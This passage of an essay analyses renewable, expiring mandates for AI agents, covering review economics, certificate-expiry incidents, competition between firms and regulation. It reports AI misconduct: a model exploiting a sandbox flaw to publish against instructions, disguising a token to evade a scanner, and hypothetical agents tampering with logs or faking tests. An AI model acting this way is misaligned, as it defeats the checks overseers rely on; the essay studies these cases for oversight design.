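where f(t) is the probability density of a failure at time t. If a failure is equally likely at any moment, this gives an average downtime of τ/2 per failure, which matches the formula for drift when d = 1. The engineers recalculate the interval after each inspection from the current age of the parts. A company could similarly give a new model a short first mandate and lengthen later ones if the reviews find nothing.

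### Sudden and irreversible harm

The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily and stops when someone notices the drift. Suppose instead that a drifting agent does all its damage at once by destroying $200,000 of customer data. The average daily cost is then c/T + h × $200,000. The second term no longer contains T, so reviewing less often always looks cheaper and the "best" interval is infinite. Reviews can still limit gradual damage, but the company has to use permissions to prevent sudden harm like this.

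In an intermediate case, an agent that has drifted has a 1% chance each day of destroying the data. The average damage is again $2,000 a day, so the formula still gives about 7 days. But even with weekly reviews, each drift carries roughly a 10% chance of losing $200,000, so a company that couldn't survive that loss shouldn't rely on the average.

*Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018) describes a rule that schedules the next inspection so that the chance of failure before then stays below a chosen limit. The rule doesn't require an estimate of the damage. For an agent that drifts once a year on average, a 2% limit means reviewing about every 7 days and a 10% limit about every 38. This works well for a machine part because an inspector can see wear and replace the part before it breaks. It will prevent harm from an agent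 only if the drift is detectable before the harm happens.

### Reviewing 200 agents

A company with 200 agents and two-hour reviews would need 400 hours a month for monthly renewals, or roughly two and a half full-time jobs. Weekly renewals would take about 1,700 hours a month, or roughly eleven jobs. At $400 a review, the annual cost would rise from just under $1 million to more than $4 million.

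The reviewers also have to understand the work, and people who understand it are often already busy. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing other people's code. If each developer reviews for eight hours a week, the weekly renewals would take all the reviewing time of 50 developers.

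Reviewers would spend most of that time on agents that hadn't drifted. If each agent drifts once a year and a review detects existing drift half the time, each drift is present at two reviews on average. Only 400 of the year's 10,400 weekly reviews, about 4%, would then contain anything to find. People's attention fades when they repeatedly approve the same kind of request, so d would probably fall below 0.5.

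Software companies have already met this problem with code written by AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests within a year. A pull request (PR) is a proposed code change that another engineer normally reviews before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

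The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The remaining human reviews also became less detailed. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

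The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones declined slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that such measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that they studied only one company, with unusually favourable conditions for adopting AI. Reviewers who approve a change without commenting may also have read it carefully.

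Reviewing a code change differs from renewing a mandate, but the result is a warning against adding decisions without adding reviewers. If this company's reviewers are typical, weekly renewals would produce four times as many signatures but little more scrutiny. In the formula, d would fall along with T.

### Lapses nobody intended

Computers use security certificates to verify each other's identity. Each certificate expires on a set date, so certificate failures give some idea of what could go wrong with expiring mandates.

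At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to the British mobile operator O2. The outage that followed lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, according to *O2 network outage* (2019) by Ofcom, the UK regulator. O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took about 12 hours.

Nobody had warned O2 that the certificate, which was part of the software's code, could cause a failure. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps to protect its network. A well-run company can therefore lose a service because of an expiry date it doesn't know about. This is a reason to keep a list of every lease its agents depend on, including those inside suppliers' products.

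Automating renewal doesn't remove the risk. *MIX XPro Outage #7* (Patti, 2026) describes an hour-long failure of an MIT website in June 2026. The certificate lasted 90 days, and the software tried to renew it 30 days before it expired. A bug elsewhere made the attempt fail, and nobody noticed until the certificate expired and customers saw errors. The company with the server agent should therefore set up an alert for any lease that is close to expiring and hasn't been renewed, whatever the reason.

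DigiCert (2026) reports that more than a third of the organizations it surveyed had an outage in the past year because of an expired certificate. Nearly one in four put the cost of their most significant certificate incident above $250,000. DigiCert sells certificate management, so it has an interest in these figures.

Unintended lapses make frequent renewal more expensive. If each renewal carries a 1% chance of a lapse that costs $40,000, the expected cost of every renewal rises by $400. In the earlier example, this doubles c and raises the best interval from 7 days to about 10.

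A lapse can also disable the monitoring while the work continues. In 2017, attackers stole personal data from the US credit bureau Equifax. Fortune (2018) reports that the breach went undetected for 76 days, partly because a system for inspecting network traffic had stopped working. According to the House Oversight Committee, Equifax had failed to renew a certificate for 19 months, so it could not see the data leaving. The government audit that Fortune cites puts the gap at 10 months. Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring important domains.

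If a company uses one agent to monitor another, the monitored agent's authority should depend on the monitor's. Otherwise the monitor's mandate could lapse and leave the other agent running unobserved.

### Mandates that depend on one another

A mandate can expire because the permission used to renew it has failed. In April 2026, the email company ImprovMX made a mistake when replacing the credential that its software used to renew certificates. The renewals then failed silently, according to ImprovMX's *Post Mortem* (2026). When the certificates expired in May, many customers could not send email for about six hours. The company learned of the problem from a report about customers who were leaving.

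The risk grows with the number of connected mandates. Suppose the online shop needs five agents with valid mandates, and each renewal has a 1% chance of failing. With monthly renewals, the chance of at least one accidental lapse in a year is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. With weekly renewals, it is about 93%.

Besides stopping any sub-agents, a company that ends a mandate early has to tell outsiders that it has ended. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, at common law, revoking an agent's authority doesn't by itself release the company from dealings with people who relied on that authority in good faith without knowing it had ended. If the head of operations ends the server agent's mandate early, a supplier who hasn't been told could still hold the company to an order the agent placed afterwards. A scheduled end date is easier to handle because the company can tell suppliers about it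 in advance.

If all 200 mandates in the example ended on the last day of the month, the company would need 400 hours of review in the days before, and any fault in the renewal system would stop every agent at once. The expired O2 certificate had a similar effect, because the same software was in use elsewhere. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* reports that the fault hit SoftBank customers in Japan on the same day. Staggering the end dates would reduce the review load to nine or ten per working day. But agents that depend on one another are easier to judge together, so the company should review them as a group and stagger the groups.

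Agents may also sit idle while they wait for a decision. If reviewers take two days after a mandate ends, an agent on a monthly mandate is idle about 6% of the time and one on a weekly mandate about 22%. Reviewing before the end date avoids this, but the reviewer then misses the last part of the agent's work. Cyber Daily's suggestion of five days' notice works for a thirty-day mandate, but with a seven-day mandate it would leave only two days of work to judge.

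Starting a fresh session at each renewal also takes time. If the agent needs three hours to read the handover and check the state of the servers, it loses about 0.4% of its time with monthly renewals, 1.8% with weekly renewals and 12.5% with daily renewals. The loss is probably larger for research, where a written summary is less likely to capture what the agent learned in the previous session.

### Cheaper ways to review

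The simplest way to save review time is to renew low-risk agents less often. Suppose that drift would do little harm in the work of 160 of the 200 agents, and the company renews those quarterly and the other 40 weekly. Renewals then take about 450 hours a month, not much more than renewing all 200 monthly. But drift among the 160 lasts 135 days on average if reviewers detect it half the time. A low-risk rating can also become outdated, for example when an agent that resized product photographs starts handling customers' uploads.

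Event-triggered review starts when something relevant changes, such as the agent's model, its tools or its rate of spending. Zhang and Zhang's rule for suspending a changed agent is one example, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also proposes checking authority again after handoffs, delays and retries. If triggers caught three quarters of all drifts immediately, scheduled reviews would have only a quarter as many to find, and the best interval in the earlier example would double to 14 days. But triggers miss gradual drift because no single event sets them off, and too many false alarms would use up the hours saved.

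The company could also have software check every agent and send only the suspicious ones to a person. If it flagged 10% of the agents each week, weekly reviews would take 40 hours instead of 400. But software tends to miss the same thing every time, so a kind of drift it can't recognize could last indefinitely, however often the software runs. The company could fully review ten more agents each week, chosen at random, which would take another 20 hours and reach each agent about once every twenty weeks.

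Automated checks may not relieve reviewers as much as this arithmetic suggests. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and developers with the heaviest load may be the most likely to use AI. Respondents rated other measures as most helpful, including organizational support for reviewing and shifting work back to the code's authors before review begins. For agents, the second measure could mean refusing to review a handover until it includes all the required test results.

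Another option is to review types of job instead of individual agents. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet company Cloudflare, has people approve a task template that defines what an agent on that task may do. Software then issues permissions for each run. It also uses logs to suggest changes, such as removing a permission that many successful runs never used. Approved changes apply only to later tasks, and renewing a credential can't extend a task's maximum lifetime.

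If the 200 agents used 15 templates, monthly reviews would take 30 hours. But a mistake in one template would affect every agent that used it, and the reviewers would no longer see what each agent had put in its notes. Silverlock's model is for tasks that end, so if it were used for indefinite work, someone would still have to decide when to start another task.

Continuous authorization goes furthest, adjusting an agent's authority whenever relevant conditions change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system in which a person sets a ceiling on the agent's authority and software works out how much of that authority the current evidence supports. As with numbered leases, a gateway refuses any action approved before the agent's authority last changed.

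Shajari tested this with a trading agent and a simulated broker. The agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 because tests supported its use in normal markets. When the market entered an unfamiliar state, those tests were still genuine but no longer applied, so the software ended live trading, cut the limit to $1,000 and required human approval. It restored the agent's authority when the market returned to normal. A change to the dashboard's colours did not affect that authority.

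In a separate benchmark, recalculating the authority took about 4 millionths of a second, not counting network delays or the gathering of evidence. Gathering evidence is likely to take far longer than the calculation. The system can respond only to changes it observes, and somebody has to specify in advance which changes matter. Shajari doesn't claim to have solved the problem of detecting drift or to have shown that the sources of evidence are trustworthy.

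Continuous authorization also has no step at which a person asks whether the work should continue. An agent could meet every condition for years while maintaining a shop that the company meant to close. The head of operations could use continuous authorization to restrict the server agent within minutes of a problem on 12 March, but she should keep the 30 March end date and require her own approval before the agent regains any authority it lost.

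## Whether competitors would accept the costs

Monthly renewals for 200 agents would cost a company just under $1 million a year in reviewers' time. A competitor that lets its agents run until somebody stops them saves that money, and its agents never sit idle waiting for a renewal decision. Some of the harm that renewals prevent would have fallen on outsiders, so the company pays for a benefit it only partly receives.

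### Two firms and a common rule

Suppose two firms compete for the same customers, and each must decide whether to put its agents on renewable mandates. The figures here are invented and are in thousands of dollars per agent per year. Renewals cost a firm 4, including staff time and accidental lapses. They reduce the firm's own expected losses by 3 and those of outsiders, such as people whose data might leak, by 5. If only one firm adopts renewals, its rival can offer a slightly cheaper or faster service and take 2 in business from it.

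A firm that renews alone gains 3, but renewing costs it 4 and it loses 2 in business to its competitor, for a net loss of 3. If a common rule makes both firms renew, neither loses business to the other, but each still has a net loss of 1. Each firm's renewals also benefit outsiders by 5, which makes their total value 3 + 5 − 4 = +4, so society would want them even though the firms don't.

This is worse than the prisoner's dilemma, because both firms would prefer that neither renewed than that both did. They would have no financial reason to sign an agreement to renew, even if it could be enforced perfectly.

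Liability changes this by making a firm pay for part of the outsiders' loss. The table compares each outcome with the one in which neither firm renews.

| Share of the outsiders' 5 that a firm bears | It renews alone | Both renew | It skips renewals while its rival renews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| 4 | +1 | +3 | +2 |

If each firm bears 2 of the outsiders' loss of 5, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both gain if both renew, but either can gain 1 more by dropping out, so somebody has to enforce the rule. If each bears 4, each does better by renewing, whatever its rival does, and no rule is necessary. In general, a common rule is in the firms' interest only if each bears more than 1, and liability can replace the rule only if each bears more than 3.

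Insurance can help if the premium depends on whether the firm renews its agents' mandates. If the insurer charges the same either way, the firm saves nothing by preventing losses to outsiders, because its premium already covers them. An insurer that offers a discount for renewals would also need to check that reviewers read the handovers, since signing without reading costs the firm far less than a real review.

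Cheaper reviews would also help. If renewals cost less than 3, firms would gain from a common rule even without liability, and if they cost less than 1, a firm would renew even if its competitors didn't. Customers might also prefer a supplier that renews, which would reduce the loss of 2 in custom or turn it into a gain.

A firm has to estimate the expected loss of 3, and it may estimate badly. A manager who has never seen an agent cause serious damage might put the loss at 1. She would then want a common rule only if her firm bore more than 3 of the outsiders' loss. The cost of reviewing is much easier to see, because it appears in the budget every month.

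### The case that short-term agents can compete

The loss of custom would be far greater than 2 if agents with long-term goals were much better at their work. In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that such agents probably wouldn't be. They were responding to the claim that an organization restricted to AIs with short-term goals would be at a severe competitive disadvantage. They think the usual loss-of-control scenario depends on that claim, because otherwise people with powerful short-term AIs could compete successfully against an AI with long-term goals.

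Their definition of a short-term goal covers any work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design, including actions such as driving a car. A company's strategy for the next decade is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Most of what a server agent does in a month is short-term in this sense.

Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect AI to be a far better engineer than any human but doubt that it would be a far better chief executive, mainly because events are harder to predict the further ahead they are. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one for tomorrow's weather but has little advantage for a day several months away. They argue that better reasoning likewise brings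 diminishing returns in long-term strategy.

They support this with Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance examination. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while doctors averaged about 1.2 and earned a third as much. This is weak evidence, because success in business may depend on abilities the test didn't measure, and chief executives' high pay could equally mean that companies value small differences in long-term judgement very highly.

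The argument about prediction is stronger, but it has an important gap. A firm that can't forecast its market ten years ahead can still be confident that more money and computing capacity will be useful then. An agent that patiently accumulates resources doesn't need an accurate forecast, which is why instrumental convergence is a concern.

Barak and Edelman also expected long-term training to be difficult. If every step carries some chance of a dead end, the chance of reaching a meaningful reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. If the chance of a dead end is 1% per step, an agent gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Developers would therefore tend to train on short objectives, and a long-term goal would emerge reliably only if it helped the agent meet them.

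They give the example of an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its future work. It could accept a low reward now for writing a faulty test, then collect easy rewards later. They think this worry is unfounded if training rewards each task separately. Krueger's experiments are a reason to be less confident, because some learners set to count only the current reward still learned to give up reward now for more at the next step.

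Even if Barak and Edelman are right that short-term AIs wouldn't be at a *severe* disadvantage, a small one can change what competing firms do. In the two-firm example, losing business worth 2 is enough to stop a firm from renewing when it otherwise would have. A renewable mandate also costs money even if the agent's work is just as good, because people have to review it.

### How short-term measures get longer

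In a reply to the essay, *Mechanism 1*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how developers could end up with long-term agents without wanting them. His example is a business that wants an AI to write good code.

1. It can judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain it, or it can run the code and reward good results. Running it is usually more informative, especially if the AI is a better engineer than the people checking it. A business that only reads the code may therefore fall behind.
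2. Rewarding results also rewards the AI for making results look good. It might tamper with logs, or fake or destroy complaints from users.
3. The business discovers some of the tampering later, perhaps when users complain by telephone, and trains the AI on those cases as examples of what not to do.
4. The AI may learn not to tamper. But it may instead learn to care about what people will find out later, and then the business has trained it to look further ahead.

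Each correction is reasonable on its own but can extend how long the AI has a reason to manage appearances. Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that this would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

A firm has reason to pay to prevent harm to itself, the 3 in the example. An agent that falsifies its employer's logs is like an accountant who falsifies the books, and companies take expensive precautions against dishonest accountants. The firm may have less reason to prevent the harm to outsiders, the 5. If a cheap fix stops the visible tampering and most of the remaining risk falls on outsiders, as with pollution, the firm may have little reason to pay for a proper fix.

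The server company can avoid its own version of this problem. If the head of operations discovers in May that the agent used in March faked a backup test, she can tighten the permissions, replace the agent and report the fault. As with renewal decisions, the danger arises if the developer trains the next model on faults that customers discovered months late.

Carlsmith describes how people might train AI systems to pursue long-term goals because they want long-term results. A company that wants to be profitable next year can more easily buy a system that accepts that goal than one that needs an informed person to judge every step. So people may well choose systems with long-term goals even where systems with short-term goals would be enough.

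All three arguments depend on how well people can judge intermediate steps. If a board can tell that each quarter's plan is sensible, it loses little by using a short-term adviser. But if the best strategy can't be explained briefly and succeeds only if the company follows it for years, reviewers would have no good reason to renew it halfway through. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work in the real world, and they doubt that a sensible board would trust an AI enough to follow one.

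### What recent long runs suggest

Agents now work productively for much longer than seemed likely in 2022. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. The model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In the Infrathon tests, most runs of 12 or 24 hours still produced improvements in the second half. A firm that interrupted such work too often would lose some of the benefit.

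This weakens the prediction that training for long tasks would remain impractical. OpenAI also reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training specifically to remember them produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI doesn't say how long these training runs were.

But a long run doesn't require a long-term goal. People can check a disproof once it is finished, so it counts as short-term work under Barak and Edelman's definition, even if finding it took days. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said in June 2026 that developers were running reinforcement learning over a week at most. He thought it more natural to expect models to learn to grab short-term reward than to develop ambitious long-term goals. So the evidence from long runs is compatible with the view that short-term systems will do most of the valuable work.

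It also suggests that monthly renewals would currently interrupt little work. If the most valuable runs last days, the company can fit several between renewals and rarely needs to stop one in the middle. The reviewers' time is the larger burden. If agents begin to do single tasks that take months, renewals could interrupt more work, and the incentive to switch to open-ended mandates would grow.

The evidence for Carlsmith's prediction is indirect. Developers are building systems that run longer because customers want the results, but neither the Erdős model nor the Infrathon agents were assigned to maximize something over years. The clearest evidence of competitive pressure comes from the software company that He and colleagues studied, where human review declined as the company set out to double its engineers' output.

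### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had a reason to stop using the same model for a while. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction in their sandbox, the isolated environment where they run, but this one often kept trying.

In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which called for a public submission on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but couldn't undo the leak, because other participants had already seen it. The leak was harmless and perhaps even useful, as six later record-setting entries cited the submission.

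In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that grants access. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran. It told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner.

This looks like the early part of Christiano's story, in which a system uses short-term skills to defeat the checks on its work. It is not evidence for the later part, because the model even explained what it was doing, and nothing in the account suggests that its actions depended on what anyone would discover months later.

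OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to be less likely to take unwanted actions without permission.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, though it gives no number, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to end every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

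On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring limited internal access several weeks earlier. This is the company's own assessment. In August, METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages, which showed that containing agents remained difficult.

OpenAI found that improving on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, which is encouraging. But in light of Christiano's argument, these new tests deserve particular attention, because a model could learn from them which kinds of misbehaviour people eventually notice. A model that behaves better on known incidents may have stopped circumventing controls, or it may be doing so less visibly, so OpenAI also needs checks that aren't used in training.

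The pause shows that a leading developer will sometimes stop using a valuable model for safety, at least temporarily. However, OpenAI was using the model internally, so it lost no customers directly, and an agent that breaks out of OpenAI's sandbox threatens OpenAI itself. In terms of the two-firm example, OpenAI's own expected loss was probably high and its immediate loss of business low. A company that sells an agent's work to customers every day would find it harder to pause.

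OpenAI suspended access because of incidents, and its account gives no expiry or renewal date for the restored access, even though its Model Spec calls for a shutdown timer in an agent's scope. A monthly renewal wouldn't have prevented an escape that took an hour, and monitoring is better protection against that. But the monitor prompts the user to decide whether to continue only when it detects a problem. The account describes no set date for making that decision when the monitor detects nothing.

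OpenAI says the first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and that it has been tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. This is sensible, because people learn to ignore a monitor that interrupts constantly. But interruptions are much easier to count than prevented accidents, so any company under pressure to work faster may reduce interruptions too far.

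### Claude Code's expiring tasks

Anthropic already sells a product, Claude Code, with a small version of a time-limited mandate. Its `/loop` command makes the agent repeat an instruction at intervals, such as checking every five minutes whether a new version of a program has passed its tests.

When Claude Code's scheduled tasks were new, in March 2026, a repeating task expired after three days. *Claude Code Deep Dive*, a blogger's guide, reproduces the program's message, "Auto-expires after 3 days", and The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks* reports the same limit. Anthropic's current documentation gives a limit of seven days, after which the task runs one last time and deletes itself.

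The expiry's stated purpose is that it "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". The server agent whose manager left the company posed the same problem. Anthropic's documentation doesn't explain why the limit went from three days to seven. The longer period might reflect demand for longer runs, or it might just be more convenient for anyone who wants a task to last a working week.

The product also has ways to schedule work without this limit. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* compares the three options, and the table here adds their current terms for repeating tasks.

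| Option | What it needs in order to run | When it ends by itself |
|---|---|---|
| `/loop` | A running session on the user's computer | Seven days after the user creates the task |
| Desktop task | The desktop app open and the computer awake | No stated expiry |
| Cloud task | Nothing on the user's computer | No general expiry, but it turns off after 72 hours without a connection to GitHub |

The expiry applies to loops, the option that already depends most on the user, since a loop stops if the session ends. The cloud task can run for months while its owner's laptop is closed, and it has no general end date. The 72-hour rule comes closest to one, but it applies only when the connection to the user's code is missing or has expired, so a forgotten task with a working connection keeps running.

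Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes recurring work, such as sorting bug reports, in which each task ends when it meets its goal but the routine (Anthropic's former name for a cloud task) "runs until you turn it off." This is an open-ended mandate made up of bounded tasks, the same structure as Karpathy's autoresearch.

A new cloud task can use all of the user's connected services unless the user removes some, and Anthropic warns that its actions appear under the user's own name. However, the saved instruction doesn't count as the user's consent to particular actions during a run. For desktop tasks, Anthropic suggests doing a trial run and choosing "always allow" for each request, so that later runs don't stall. The user can revoke these approvals, but the documentation mentions no expiry date.

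Even with the seven-day limit, a task may be able to continue without a new human decision. According to the documentation, users who need more time should cancel the task and create it again. But the agent itself creates these tasks by calling a scheduling tool, so a user could probably tell it to schedule a replacement during the final run. A renewable mandate would have to prevent the agent from renewing its own task this way.

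This product shows that a commercial developer will include an automatic expiry when it inconveniences users little, though one product can't show what the whole market wants. The same developer offers options without an expiry for work that people want to run reliably and unattended. Letting organizations require an end date and a named owner for every cloud task would be a modest improvement. Organizations can already turn cloud tasks off, but only for everyone, so they must allow all such work or none.

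### Why certificates could have shorter lives

A whole industry has accepted more frequent renewal of website certificates. The maximum lifetime of a public certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and it will fall to 100 in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029. A site that once needed one certificate a year will then need at least eight.

In 2019 the companies that issue certificates voted down a proposal to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate to about a year. Apple then announced that its Safari browser would reject new certificates lasting more than 398 days, and other browser makers adopted the same limit. In 2025 Apple proposed cutting the maximum to 47 days, and no member of the industry body, the CA/Browser Forum, voted against it.

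The browser makers could impose the limit because almost every website depends on them. Browsers show a security warning when a site's certificate lasts too long, so no issuer can win customers by selling one. In the two-firm example, this eliminates the 2 in custom. The browser makers could also insist more easily because they didn't have to pay for most of the extra renewals.

Free services such as Let's Encrypt had spent a decade issuing 90-day certificates that software could renew automatically. For a site with working automation, renewing eight times a year instead of once adds very little work.

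Cloud providers could play a similar role for agents. If the few largest refused any agent credential that lasted more than thirty days, a firm couldn't gain an advantage by using a longer one on their machines. But they sell the computing time that agents use, so they have less reason to enforce time limits than browser makers do. Firms could also run their agents on other companies' machines.

The bigger difference is that automatic renewal works well for website certificates but defeats the purpose of a mandate. A certificate mainly shows that whoever requested it controls the website, which software can check. Renewing a mandate requires a person to decide that the work should continue. If cloud providers enforced only the expiry date, many firms would do what website owners have done and use a script to renew on time.

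*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to separate the two. A human owner grants a long-term "standing delegation", which allows software to create a short-lived permission for each run. Each run uses the organization's latest rules, and the owner can revoke the delegation. The software can handle the short-lived permissions as it handles certificates. For a renewable mandate, the standing delegation would also need an end date that only a person could extend.

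A cloud provider could require a named person to approve each extension with a physical security key. This would stop scripts from approving extensions, but not people who approve every request. A very short compulsory interval might make matters worse, since Surapani and colleagues warn that excessive reauthorization leads to fatigue and to broad grants that reuse an earlier approval. A common rule for agents should therefore set a maximum interval that a conscientious reviewer can sustain, and let firms choose shorter ones.

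### Laws, standards and the White House accord

The EU AI Act's human oversight rules require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can monitor them, override their output, interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, and stay aware of automation bias. These rules don't require a system's authority to expire unless someone renews it, so an open-ended mandate with a good stop button could comply.

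The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). An agent that looks after an online shop's servers would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

Security standards come closer in practice. An online shop that handles card payments has to follow PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. The standard requires the shop to review periodically what its software accounts can access, and requires management to acknowledge that the access is still appropriate. The server agent's account could easily fall under this rule. But if the company forgets the review, the account keeps working, even though the company has broken the standard.

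The US government's security catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, includes a control that automatically disables or removes temporary accounts after a set period. It covers an agent only if the organization gives the agent a temporary account, so a company could avoid the control by calling the server agent's account permanent. Extending the control to all agents' accounts would be a small change in wording, though organizations would still need a rule about who may renew those accounts.

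On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these in itself makes an agent's mandate expire. An auditor could check whether a company renews its agents' mandates properly, but only if the company's internal controls required renewals. The accord is also not legally binding. In the two-firm example, a voluntary agreement is least reliable when the firms need one, because each can gain by dropping out.

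Liability law may matter more, because it can make a firm bear some of the outsiders' loss even if it has no rules on renewals. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets individuals claim compensation for damage caused by defects, including the destruction of their personal data, without proving fault.

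Product liability claims are mainly against manufacturers. If a defective agent destroys a customer's files, the developer may have to pay, while the company that used the agent without properly renewing its mandate pays less or nothing. The developer would then have a reason to build expiry dates into the agent, but the company using it would still have a reason to switch them off.
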